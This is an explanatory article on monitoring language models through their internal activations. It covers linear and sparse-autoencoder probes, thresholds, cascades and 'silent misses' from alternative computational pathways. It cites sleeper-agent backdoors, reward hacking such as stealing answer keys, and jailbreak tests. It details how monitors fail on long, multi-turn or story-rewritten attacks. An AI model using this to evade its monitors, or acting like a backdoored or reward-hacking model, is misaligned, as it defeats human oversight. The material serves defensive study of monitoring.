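# Monitoring Language Models Through Their Internal Activations, and Testing for Silent Misses

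## What an internal monitor reads and what a silent miss is

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers who offer one to the public want to know when it does something they have prohibited, such as explaining how to build a bomb or deceiving the person it is working for. A *monitor* is any system that scores a model's inputs, internal states or outputs and flags some cases for action or review. Many monitors score text, either the user's request or the model's answer. An internal monitor scores the numbers the model computes between the two. Some AI laboratories now run internal monitors on live products.

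An internal monitor depends on a particular signal in those numbers. A model may be able to produce the same behaviour without that signal, and the monitor then raises no flag, which is called a *silent miss*. Silent misses are hard to count because nobody finds out about them unless the failure shows up in some other way.

### From text to activations

The model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, keeps the name "Anna" as one token but splits "Bartholomew" into two or three, as Munigety reports in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026). The model then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors pass through the model's layers along the *residual stream*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the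 field, compares this stream to a shared memory that each layer reads from and adds to without clearing.

Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for one word can pick up something from the words before it. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token's vector at a time. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as

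$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what attention adds and $f_i^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. At the end, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities. It picks a next token, appends it and starts again.

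An *activation* is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a 15-token prompt yields 180 activations, or 138,240 numbers, before the model generates any text. These numbers are easy to record, but people can't read them like a sentence, so researchers have built tools to find signals in them.

### Finding a signal, and interfering with it

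A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that tends to be active when some recognisable property is present. For example, suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2, 1, 0), and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) goes with talk of explosives. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0, which measures how strongly the feature is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires a feature to affect what the model does, though monitoring doesn't require this condition. The survey treats the idea that properties correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

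A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether a property or behaviour is present. A linear probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. It multiplies the activation $h$ by a learned list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Barez and colleagues describe an even simpler probe, which MacDiarmid and colleagues tested in 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden dangerous policy that switches on when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024 instead of 2023. MacDiarmid's team took short exchanges in which a human asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous. They averaged the activations where the answer was yes, subtracted the average where it was no, and used the resulting direction as the detector.

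Training a probe takes labelled examples, though they need not show the behaviour itself: the sleeper-agent exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

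where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation, $z$ lists how much of each feature went into it, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features at all. That price pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Barez and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary dictionary of four features: mathematical notation, chemicals for explosives, military equipment and furniture. An activation from the middle of a bomb recipe might come out as a large amount of "chemicals" and no "furniture", and a monitor could flag any text on which the "chemicals" entry runs high. Someone still has to work out what each learned feature stands for, usually from the passages that activate it most.

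*Ablation* means removing a component or direction from the computation to see how the output changes. In the three-number example, removing the explosives direction from (2, 1, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), and the remaining layers run on that. If the model still writes the recipe, it can do so without the direction on that input.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see which parts of the first run's output carry over. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with Rome. A researcher copies the activation at the end of "Eiffel Tower" into the same place in the Colosseum run. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation carries the landmark's location and the later layers use it.

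### From scores to error rates

A probe or an SAE feature gives each case a score, and the monitor flags cases that score above a *threshold*. *Recall* is the share of positive cases in a test set that the monitor flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. *ROC-AUC* (also AUROC) summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. The sleeper-agent probe's ROC-AUC was above 0.99.

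A monitor with a high ROC-AUC can still have poor recall at any threshold an operator would accept. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to spot conversations that might lead to significant harm. Their preferred design averaged a ROC-AUC above 0.95 on the development data. On the test sets, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless cases, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model they tested as a monitor caught 55%.

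The probability that a flag is correct depends on the *base rate*, which is the share of all cases in which the behaviour occurs. McKenzie and colleagues used test sets that were half high-stakes and half low-stakes. In 10,000 cases split this way, a monitor with 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 2,150 correct flags and 50 false ones. If the behaviour occurs in only 1% of cases, the same monitor catches 43 of the 100 real ones and raises 99 false alarms among the 9,900 others, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. Recall is still 43% because it depends only on the positive cases.

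Developers accept such numbers mainly because reading activations takes so little compute. The deployed model has already computed them, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than medium-sized language-model monitors of similar accuracy. They therefore suggest using probes as a first filter before a monitor that needs more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also attributes the efficiency of probes to their reuse of the model's internal features, and in preliminary experiments in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes beat language-model monitors with far more parameters. The second reason to use activations is that they may reveal what the text does not. Monitoring the model's written reasoning is not a safe substitute, because such a monitor can fail even when the model needs the reasoning to do the task, according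 to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), which tested harmless behaviours in models of up to 31 billion parameters. This second reason is weaker than the first, however, because the original activations may add little. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) compared monitors that had the activations of the original run with monitors that had only activations from altered versions of the transcript. The original activations added at most 0.014 ROC-AUC over the strongest of these controls, though they helped notably on cases whose label changed under paraphrase.

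### Three claims about a signal

In monitoring, a *behaviour* is something the model does, such as writing out working instructions for a bomb. It has to be described without reference to the model's internals, because if "deception" meant whatever activates the deception feature, a monitor on that feature would catch every case by definition.

Suppose a feature turns out to be active in every test case of some behaviour. People easily slide between three claims about it:

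- the signal accompanies the behaviour;
- the signal helps cause the behaviour;
- the behaviour cannot occur without the signal.

Accuracy on labelled cases is evidence only that the signal accompanies the behaviour in similar cases. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target. Showing that the signal helps cause the behaviour requires an intervention such as ablation or patching. Showing that the behaviour cannot occur without the signal requires much more evidence, because the claim covers every input the model might receive, and an ablation that stops the behaviour on a thousand prompts doesn't test the others. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, since the model may normally use the signal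 but compensate in another way when it is removed.

Munigety's experiment on GPT-2 small shows that one of the claims can be true when another is false. Before running it, he wrote down three possible outcomes similar to those above. He then found features that perfectly separated the cases he was looking for from the rest, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. Ablating one of them weakened the matching prediction, so that feature helped cause the behaviour. But when he ablated fifteen at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts.

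A monitor can detect a behaviour from a signal that accompanies it, even if the signal doesn't cause it. Smoke alarms work this way, since smoke doesn't cause fires. Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent probe on the same ground, arguing that a safety filter has to detect that something is present but doesn't need to explain the mechanism. However, a smoke alarm misses burning methanol, which gives off almost no smoke, and no number of successful tests on wood fires would reveal the problem. Similarly, a monitor's signal has to accompany the behaviour in every way the model actually produces it.

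Causal evidence bears on this indirectly. If a model uses a signal on some route to a behaviour, the correlation between them on that route is less likely to be an accident of the test data. But this evidence does not cover routes on which the model does not use the signal. Proof that the behaviour cannot occur without the signal would cover every route. Barez and colleagues regard strict necessity as hard to achieve in practice, because many behaviours rest on redundant routes.

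### Coverage

A *pathway* is a chain of internal computation that is enough to produce the behaviour on some inputs. A model might print a bomb recipe because it recalls the chemistry from its training, or because it copies the recipe from a document the user pasted in. These are plausibly different pathways. MLPs often retrieve facts, while copying can rely on *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current passage and continue it the same way. Both pathways could produce identical text, but a monitor built on examples of recall might not detect the behaviour when the model copies.

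*Coverage* is the share of real occurrences of the behaviour, over all pathways in use, that the monitor flags. Assign each occurrence to one pathway, counting a mixture of pathways as a pathway of its own, and coverage is a weighted average:

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_k s_k \, r_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of occurrences that come by pathway $k$ and $r_k$ is the monitor's recall on that pathway. Recall on a test set is the same sum with the test set's shares in place of the real ones, so it equals coverage only if the test set mirrors deployment. (Barez and colleagues use "behavioural coverage" for something else, the fraction of inputs on which intervening on a component has a meaningful effect.)

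A monitor might have a recall of 0.99 on pathway A and 0.05 on pathway B. The developer's test cases might nearly all involve pathway A, while the traffic is more mixed.

| | Share on A | Share on B | Flagged via A | Flagged via B | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.970 | 0.001 | 0.971 |
| Traffic | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.015 | 0.708 |

The monitor's weights and threshold are the same in both rows. Out of 1,000 occurrences, it misses about 29 with the test set's mix and 292 with the traffic's mix. Each percentage point of the mix that moves from A to B lowers coverage by 0.94 points.

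ROC-AUC has the same problem, because it also averages over positive cases. If a monitor's ROC-AUC is 0.999 on A and 0.5 (chance level) on B, measured against the same harmless cases, its overall ROC-AUC is 0.989 on the test set but would be 0.849 on the traffic.

A developer who relies on the test set would also misjudge what to fix. Raising recall on A from 0.99 to 1.00 lifts the test result to 0.981, and raising recall on B from 0.05 to 0.50 lifts it to 0.980, so the two improvements look about equally worthwhile. In the traffic, however, the improvement on A brings coverage to 0.715, while the improvement on B brings it to 0.843.

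Even the recall of 0.05 may overstate what the monitor detects on pathway B. If B carries no trace of the signal, its cases score like harmless ones, and the monitor flags them at its false positive rate. If that rate is 5%, a recall of 0.05 would mean that the monitor detects nothing on B.

A *silent miss* is an occurrence of the monitor's target that raises no flag and leaves no other sign that the monitor failed. Other misses may be noticed because a user complains or a separate filter on the output catches the text. Barez and colleagues list silent misses among the operational risks of such tools, because a monitor built on SAE features can stop tracking its target on some kinds of input without the system reporting an error.

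The operator's records may even be misleading. With 1,000 occurrences a month in the test set's proportions, the monitor raises 971 correct flags. If users drift towards pathway B until the mix is 70/30, the count falls to 708, and the operator might conclude that misuse is declining. If occurrences also rise to 1,372 a month over the same period, the count stays at 971 while misses rise from 29 to 401.

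## Building a monitor from a model's activations

To build an internal monitor, a developer defines the behaviour, collects examples of it, chooses which activations to read, trains a classifier on them, combines the classifier's scores across a text and sets a threshold. Any of these steps can cause the monitor to miss some forms of the behaviour. Testing often fails to reveal these misses, because developers tend to build the test set from the same definition and kinds of example as the training set.

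János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed these steps in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since used their findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic have published work on similar monitors.

### Defining the behaviour

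A usable definition lets two people label the same cases separately and mostly agree. Small labelling errors matter because the behaviour is usually rare. Suppose 100 cases in 10,000 are real, and a labeller recognises all of them but also mislabels 2% of the harmless ones. The labeller then marks 298 cases as positive, 198 of them wrongly. Scored against these labels, a perfect monitor would appear to have a recall of 34%. Raw agreement can be high even when the labels are poor, since two labellers who each marked a random 1% of cases would agree on 98% of them. It is better to measure agreement on a set with plenty of positives.

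McKenzie and colleagues chose "high-stakes" as their target, a concept they acknowledge is fuzzy. They had GPT-4o rate each text's stakes and how confident it was, both from 1 to 10, and they discarded texts with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. People who checked a sample largely agreed with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with one another. But the filter also removed borderline cases from the test sets, so the 43% recall of their best probe applies only to clear cases. Recall on borderline cases is probably lower, since the probes did worse on datasets whose human labellers agreed less.

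Reported rates also depend on how a behaviour is defined. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward in a training or test environment without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by stealing the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs, across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for AI agents. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, including monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the problem being large. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include recognising that a task is an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. Two labellers could easily disagree about whether a model is reward hacking if it reasons about the hidden tests and then solves the task honestly.

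### Collecting examples

Real examples are often scarce or private, so developers write their own or have a language model generate them. The main danger is that the generated positive examples share something besides the behaviour. When McKenzie's team asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied on particular words. The team then had it invent situations first and write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which classifies a text only by the words it contains, and removed messages whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

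Some of the problem remained. The probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and deleting "emergency" flipped the classification. The probe also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

A difference-of-means probe, the kind that MacDiarmid's team used on the sleeper agent, shows how a shared phrase gets into a monitor. The probe is

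$$d = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = d \cdot h$$

where $\mu_{+}$ is the average activation over the positives and $\mu_{-}$ the average over the negatives. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks harmful intent, and the second tracks the phrase "Write step-by-step instructions for", which the generator happened to put in every positive. The positives average (2, 3). If the negatives are ordinary chat, they average (0, 0), and $d$ is (2, 3). If the negatives are harmless requests that use the same phrase, they average (0, 3), and $d$ is (2, 0).

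| Case | Activation | Score, chat as negatives | Score, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the phrase | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| Harmful, without it | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless, with the phrase | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 |

When the negative examples are chat, the monitor gives a request for "step-by-step instructions" for baking a cake a higher score than a harmful request that doesn't use that phrase. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request also flags the cake request. A test set from the same generator would not show this problem, because all its positives would contain the phrase and all its negatives would lack it.

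For Gemini, cybersecurity experts supplied matched negatives, such as a request to explain how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Formatting can also be a cue, and matching removes only the cues that someone notices. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, write in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025) that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in details such as ending in brackets, so they had to normalise the formatting.

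The positive examples also need variety. Google's training set had 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and turns malicious over several messages. The probe the team selected missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26.3% of multi-turn ones. The shortage of multi-turn examples may not fully explain this gap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a monitor, also missed a larger share of multi-turn attacks (20.9%) than of short ones (16.0%).

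Even a few real cases are worth having if a developer can get them. McKenzie's team found that adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run significantly improved the probe, and that with more examples it outperformed their best prompted language model. They measured the improvement on the same datasets that supplied the examples, so it may not extend to other datasets.

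Goodfire found a direction for its reward-hacking probes by taking a difference of mean activations over simple synthetic code. To check what the direction represented, the company searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its images. These passages suggest that even simple examples can yield a direction that represents gaming a metric in general, rather than a quirk of the code samples. If so, the probe might miss a memorised solution, because a model could copy one in the same way that it writes any familiar code, without activating anything related to cheating.

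According to Goodfire, the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss. The strength of the evidence for generalisation depends on which kinds of hack were absent from the synthetic code. If the code included programs with hard-coded test answers, catching hard-coded answers in an agent's work shows that the probe works in a new setting, but not that it would catch a new kind of hack. Testing the probe on copying from memory would check whether it can, but only if none of the training examples involved such copying.

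### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Developers usually read a layer near the middle of the model. The Gemini probes read the layer halfway up. McKenzie's team chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, repeatedly training on one part of the training data and testing on the rest. Cross-validation finds the layer where the training examples are easiest to separate, but a form of the behaviour missing from those examples may be easier to detect at another layer. Anthropic researchers have avoided this choice by using activations from every layer.

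A probe can miss whole classes of cases because of which tokens it reads. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* read only the user's prompt, so they cannot catch an innocent-looking request that leads to a harmful answer. Within a prompt, the simplest option is to read only the last token, but this works only if attention has already moved the relevant information there. The last-token probe consistently performed poorly in the high-stakes study. Smith's team, by contrast, detected harmful prompts about equally well whether they read only the marker that ends the user's message or took the highest score on any token.

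### Training the classifier

A logistic probe outputs a probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, as in the previous section. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is positive and 0 if it is harmless. A positive example with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the training works hardest on confident mistakes.

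A difference of means weights each coordinate in proportion to how much the two averages differ on it. Logistic regression can give a large weight to a small difference if it is reliable. It therefore usually fits the training examples better, including their accidental regularities. If a stock phrase perfectly separates the positives from the negatives, the probe can bring the training loss close to zero using the phrase alone, and training then does little to make it detect harm.

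More elaborate classifiers, such as the Gemini team's, first pass each activation through a small neural network. The team also generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions. The designs in the team's main comparison differed mainly in how they combined scores from many tokens. For each design, the team trained probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Selecting the best of the 100 helped a little, but the choice of design mattered more than ten times as much.

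### Combining token scores

The simplest way to combine a probe's token scores is to average them. Suppose a probe flags any text whose average score is above 0. An attack takes up 40 tokens that score 6 each, and all other tokens score −2. In a 100-token prompt, the average is (40 × 6 − 60 × 2) / 100 = 1.2, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, such as a request with several code repositories attached, the same attack gives an average of −1.9996, so the probe misses it. A prompt with no attack averages −2. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the average scores of harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.0004.

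An attention probe uses a weighted average, and learns the weights:

$$S = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,q \cdot h_k}}$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines its score. This was the best design on McKenzie et al.'s development data, though plain averaging came close. McKenzie et al. suggest that these designs did well because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The weighting can also cause errors. In one message about a jammer, the word "jammer" got a high score, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

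Attention delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. Suppose $q \cdot h_j$ is 5 higher on the attack tokens than on the others. Each attack token then gets about 148 times the weight of any other token. In the 100-token prompt, the attack tokens get 99% of the total weight and the score is 5.9. In the 900,000-token prompt, they get 0.7% and the score falls to −1.95.

Taking a maximum avoids this problem. The Gemini team's MultiMax probe keeps only the highest-scoring token (it does this for several learned vectors $v$ and adds up the results). Another of their designs computes the attention-weighted average inside every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

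$$S = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j \,(v \cdot h_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

In the example, some windows lie entirely inside the attack, so the score is 6 however long the prompt is. But a longer text has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 100-token prompt would set off the monitor 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

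Both problems appear in Google's results. The team trained all but one of these probes only on short prompts, then tested them on attacks placed before, after or between code repositories.

| Classifier | Short attacks: miss rate | Long-prompt attacks: miss rate | Long harmless prompts: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
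| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A developer who tested only short prompts would have thought the plain-average and attention probes were adequate. Adding long prompts to the training data fixed the attention probe but raised the training cost 22-fold. The windowed design did almost as well without training on long prompts, and the team chose it for further experiments.

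No single design was best on every kind of test. On attacks that unfold over several messages, the probe with ten-token windows missed 26.3% and the ordinary attention probe missed 35.9%, although one might expect such short windows to do badly there. The windowed probe did much worse on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, missing 42.5% of them, while the prompted Flash model missed 20.7%.

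### Setting the threshold

The developer sets the threshold by running the monitor on harmless cases and choosing how many false alarms to accept. If those cases are easier than real traffic, the threshold will be too low, and raising it after launch will make the monitor miss more attacks. Suppose the scores of harmless chat follow a bell curve centered on 0, and the scores of real attacks follow one centered on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless chat and catches 75% of attacks. The product then launches to programmers, whose harmless requests score 1 on average, and the monitor flags 9% of those requests. To get back to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold to 3.33, which catches only 37% of attacks.

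In the Gemini work, the harmless prompts used to set the threshold came from real traffic, with personal information removed, and from other sources. None were about coding, but all the harmless short prompts in the test were. The test therefore showed whether the threshold still worked on a different kind of traffic. The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms in legitimate security questions. Under these weights, which the team chose because attacks are very rare, one extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of misses on a set of attacks. The choice may be sensible, but it means the developer has accepted some misses in advance, and the operator should know how many.

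Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate also requires a lot of data. The validation set held 8,283 short harmless prompts, so a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of them would depend on about eight prompts. The set contained no long prompts.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A developer can accept many more false alarms if a flag only triggers a second check. The high-stakes probes had substantially better recall at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. In a *cascade*, the probe scores every case and a language model examines only some of them. Google's version treats cases that score below a lower threshold as harmless and those above an upper threshold as attacks, and it sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on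 everything. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is better established than the reduction in error. Anthropic researchers have also tested cascades that run a probe first.

A cascade of this kind still has the probe's silent misses, because the language model can correct the probe only when the probe's score is in the uncertain range. An attack that doesn't produce the signal the probe detects will usually score below the lower threshold, so the cascade never passes it to the language model.

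It also matters which cases the probe sends to the second stage. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases whose scores ranked closest to the median. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the second stage, the combined system matched the Llama model's own performance while running it on only 40% of cases. But their test sets were half positive, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between positives and negatives. In traffic with 1% positives, the median case is almost certainly harmless. The Llama model would then review ordinary conversations, while a suspicious case in the top 5% of scores would keep its probe score without further review.

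### One feature, many features or the whole activation

All the probes so far are *dense*, meaning they use every number in the activation. A monitor can instead use the features of a sparse autoencoder, either by flagging text whenever one chosen feature is high or by training a probe on a handful of features. Many researchers expected such monitors to work better on unfamiliar cases, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental cues.

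Smith's team at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful requests to Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some requests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and kept two jailbreaks out of training. They also included harmless tasks that quoted a harmful request, such as counting its words. No single feature could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, and it also did well on new cases of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. A dense probe was nearly perfect on both. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the two probes.

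A dense probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse on unfamiliar cases, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. Another possible reason, Smith and colleagues suggest, is that the model does not represent harmful intent as a single concept. If so, a dense probe can combine many weaker signals, but a monitor on one feature would catch only the requests that activate that feature.

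Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained a logistic probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding these probes to the available methods improved performance when they picked the best method for each task on validation data. With plenty of data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce, classes unbalanced or labels wrong. On eight tasks where the test cases differed from the training cases, for instance because they were in another language, SAE probes often did worse than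 ordinary logistic regression. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, calls these results "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments on the DeepMind post that such experiments do not test whether autoencoders find the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not make sparse probes generalise better than dense ones. He thought a fairer test would have people read the feature descriptions and exclude irrelevant features. A co-author of the post replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the autoencoder missed the concept. This dispute matters less than the results to someone choosing a monitor, because the dense probe caught more either way. Reading feature descriptions, as Marks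 proposed, is still useful for finding bad training data. Smith's team found the bracket cue by looking at SAE features, though Kantamneni's team got similar results with simpler methods.

The main evidence for SAE probes comes from a commercial deployment. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a monitor for personal information, such as names and addresses, in English and Japanese messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probes only on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The SAE probes kept considerably more of their recall on the real messages than dense probes did, with attention probes in between, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

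Goodfire had a commercial interest in this result too, but its report includes results that count against the product. A much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat them when a partial match was enough. The SAE probes also did not outperform dense probes on English-only data. Goodfire offers possible reasons why its findings differ from the earlier ones, including a larger gap between training and real data, a smaller feature dictionary, the need to label each token separately and the amount of Japanese text. The English-only result fits the last of these. Together, the studies favour starting with a dense probe and switching to SAE features only if they do better on labelled real cases.

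The Rakuten monitor also differs from the others in that it reads the activations of a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the one answering the user. This is enough for finding an address in a message, because the text contains all the necessary information. But the second model's activations don't record how the first model produced its answer. If two different internal processes in the first model led to the same words, the monitor would receive the same input in both cases.

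## How one behaviour can arise from several pathways

A language model can often still do a task after researchers remove a component it uses for that task. This shows that the model has some redundancy, but whether redundancy causes a monitor to miss cases depends on how the pathways divide the work.

*Parallel pathways* are active on the same input, and each contributes to the behaviour. A *backup pathway* contributes little until something disrupts another pathway, and then it makes up for part of the lost contribution. *Alternative pathways* produce the same behaviour on different inputs, so one can be active while the other is inactive.

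Suppose a model has two pathways, A and B, and the behaviour occurs whenever their strengths add up to at least 1. A monitor reads only A. The table gives the strengths on two inputs and the result if a researcher removes A on the first.

| Pathways | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 1 with A removed | Monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | A = 1, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 1 | B = 1, behaviour continues | Both inputs |
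| Backup | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 | B = 1, behaviour continues | Both inputs |
| Alternative | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 | B = 0, behaviour stops | Input 1 only |

The monitor misses a case only when the pathways are alternatives. This is also the only row in which removing A stops the behaviour, so a researcher who tried the removal only on input 1 would conclude that the behaviour depends on A. In the other two rows, the same researcher would conclude that the model does not need A, and might distrust a monitor that catches every case.

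In real models, both pathways can be partly active. A might fall to 0.4 on some inputs while B rises to 0.6, and the monitor's threshold then determines whether it catches those cases.

### Name movers and their backups

The best-known backup pathway is in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured performance by the *logit difference*, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

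Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass this information on and steer the final group, three *name-mover heads*, away from "John". The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

To find the name movers, the team replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing the name movers' contributions lowered the logit difference the most. The team then checked that these heads copy names by calculating what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

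They then removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which the team called *backup name movers*, had taken over. Four closely resembled the name movers, but two attended equally to both names, and one normally attended more to the wrong name.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal on their own sentences. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups were therefore helping to compensate for the removal. But they also contributed before it, so the difference between a backup pathway and a parallel one is a matter of degree.

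A monitor that reads the name movers would still work on these sentences, because the name movers are active whenever nobody interferes with the model. Backups like these may also explain why GPT-2 small stayed accurate after Munigety ablated fifteen features.

For monitoring, it matters more whether the backup heads ever act alone. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that on more varied text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any intervention. If the name movers are inactive on some of those texts, the backups are an alternative pathway, and a monitor on the name movers would miss those cases. They don't say how often this happens.

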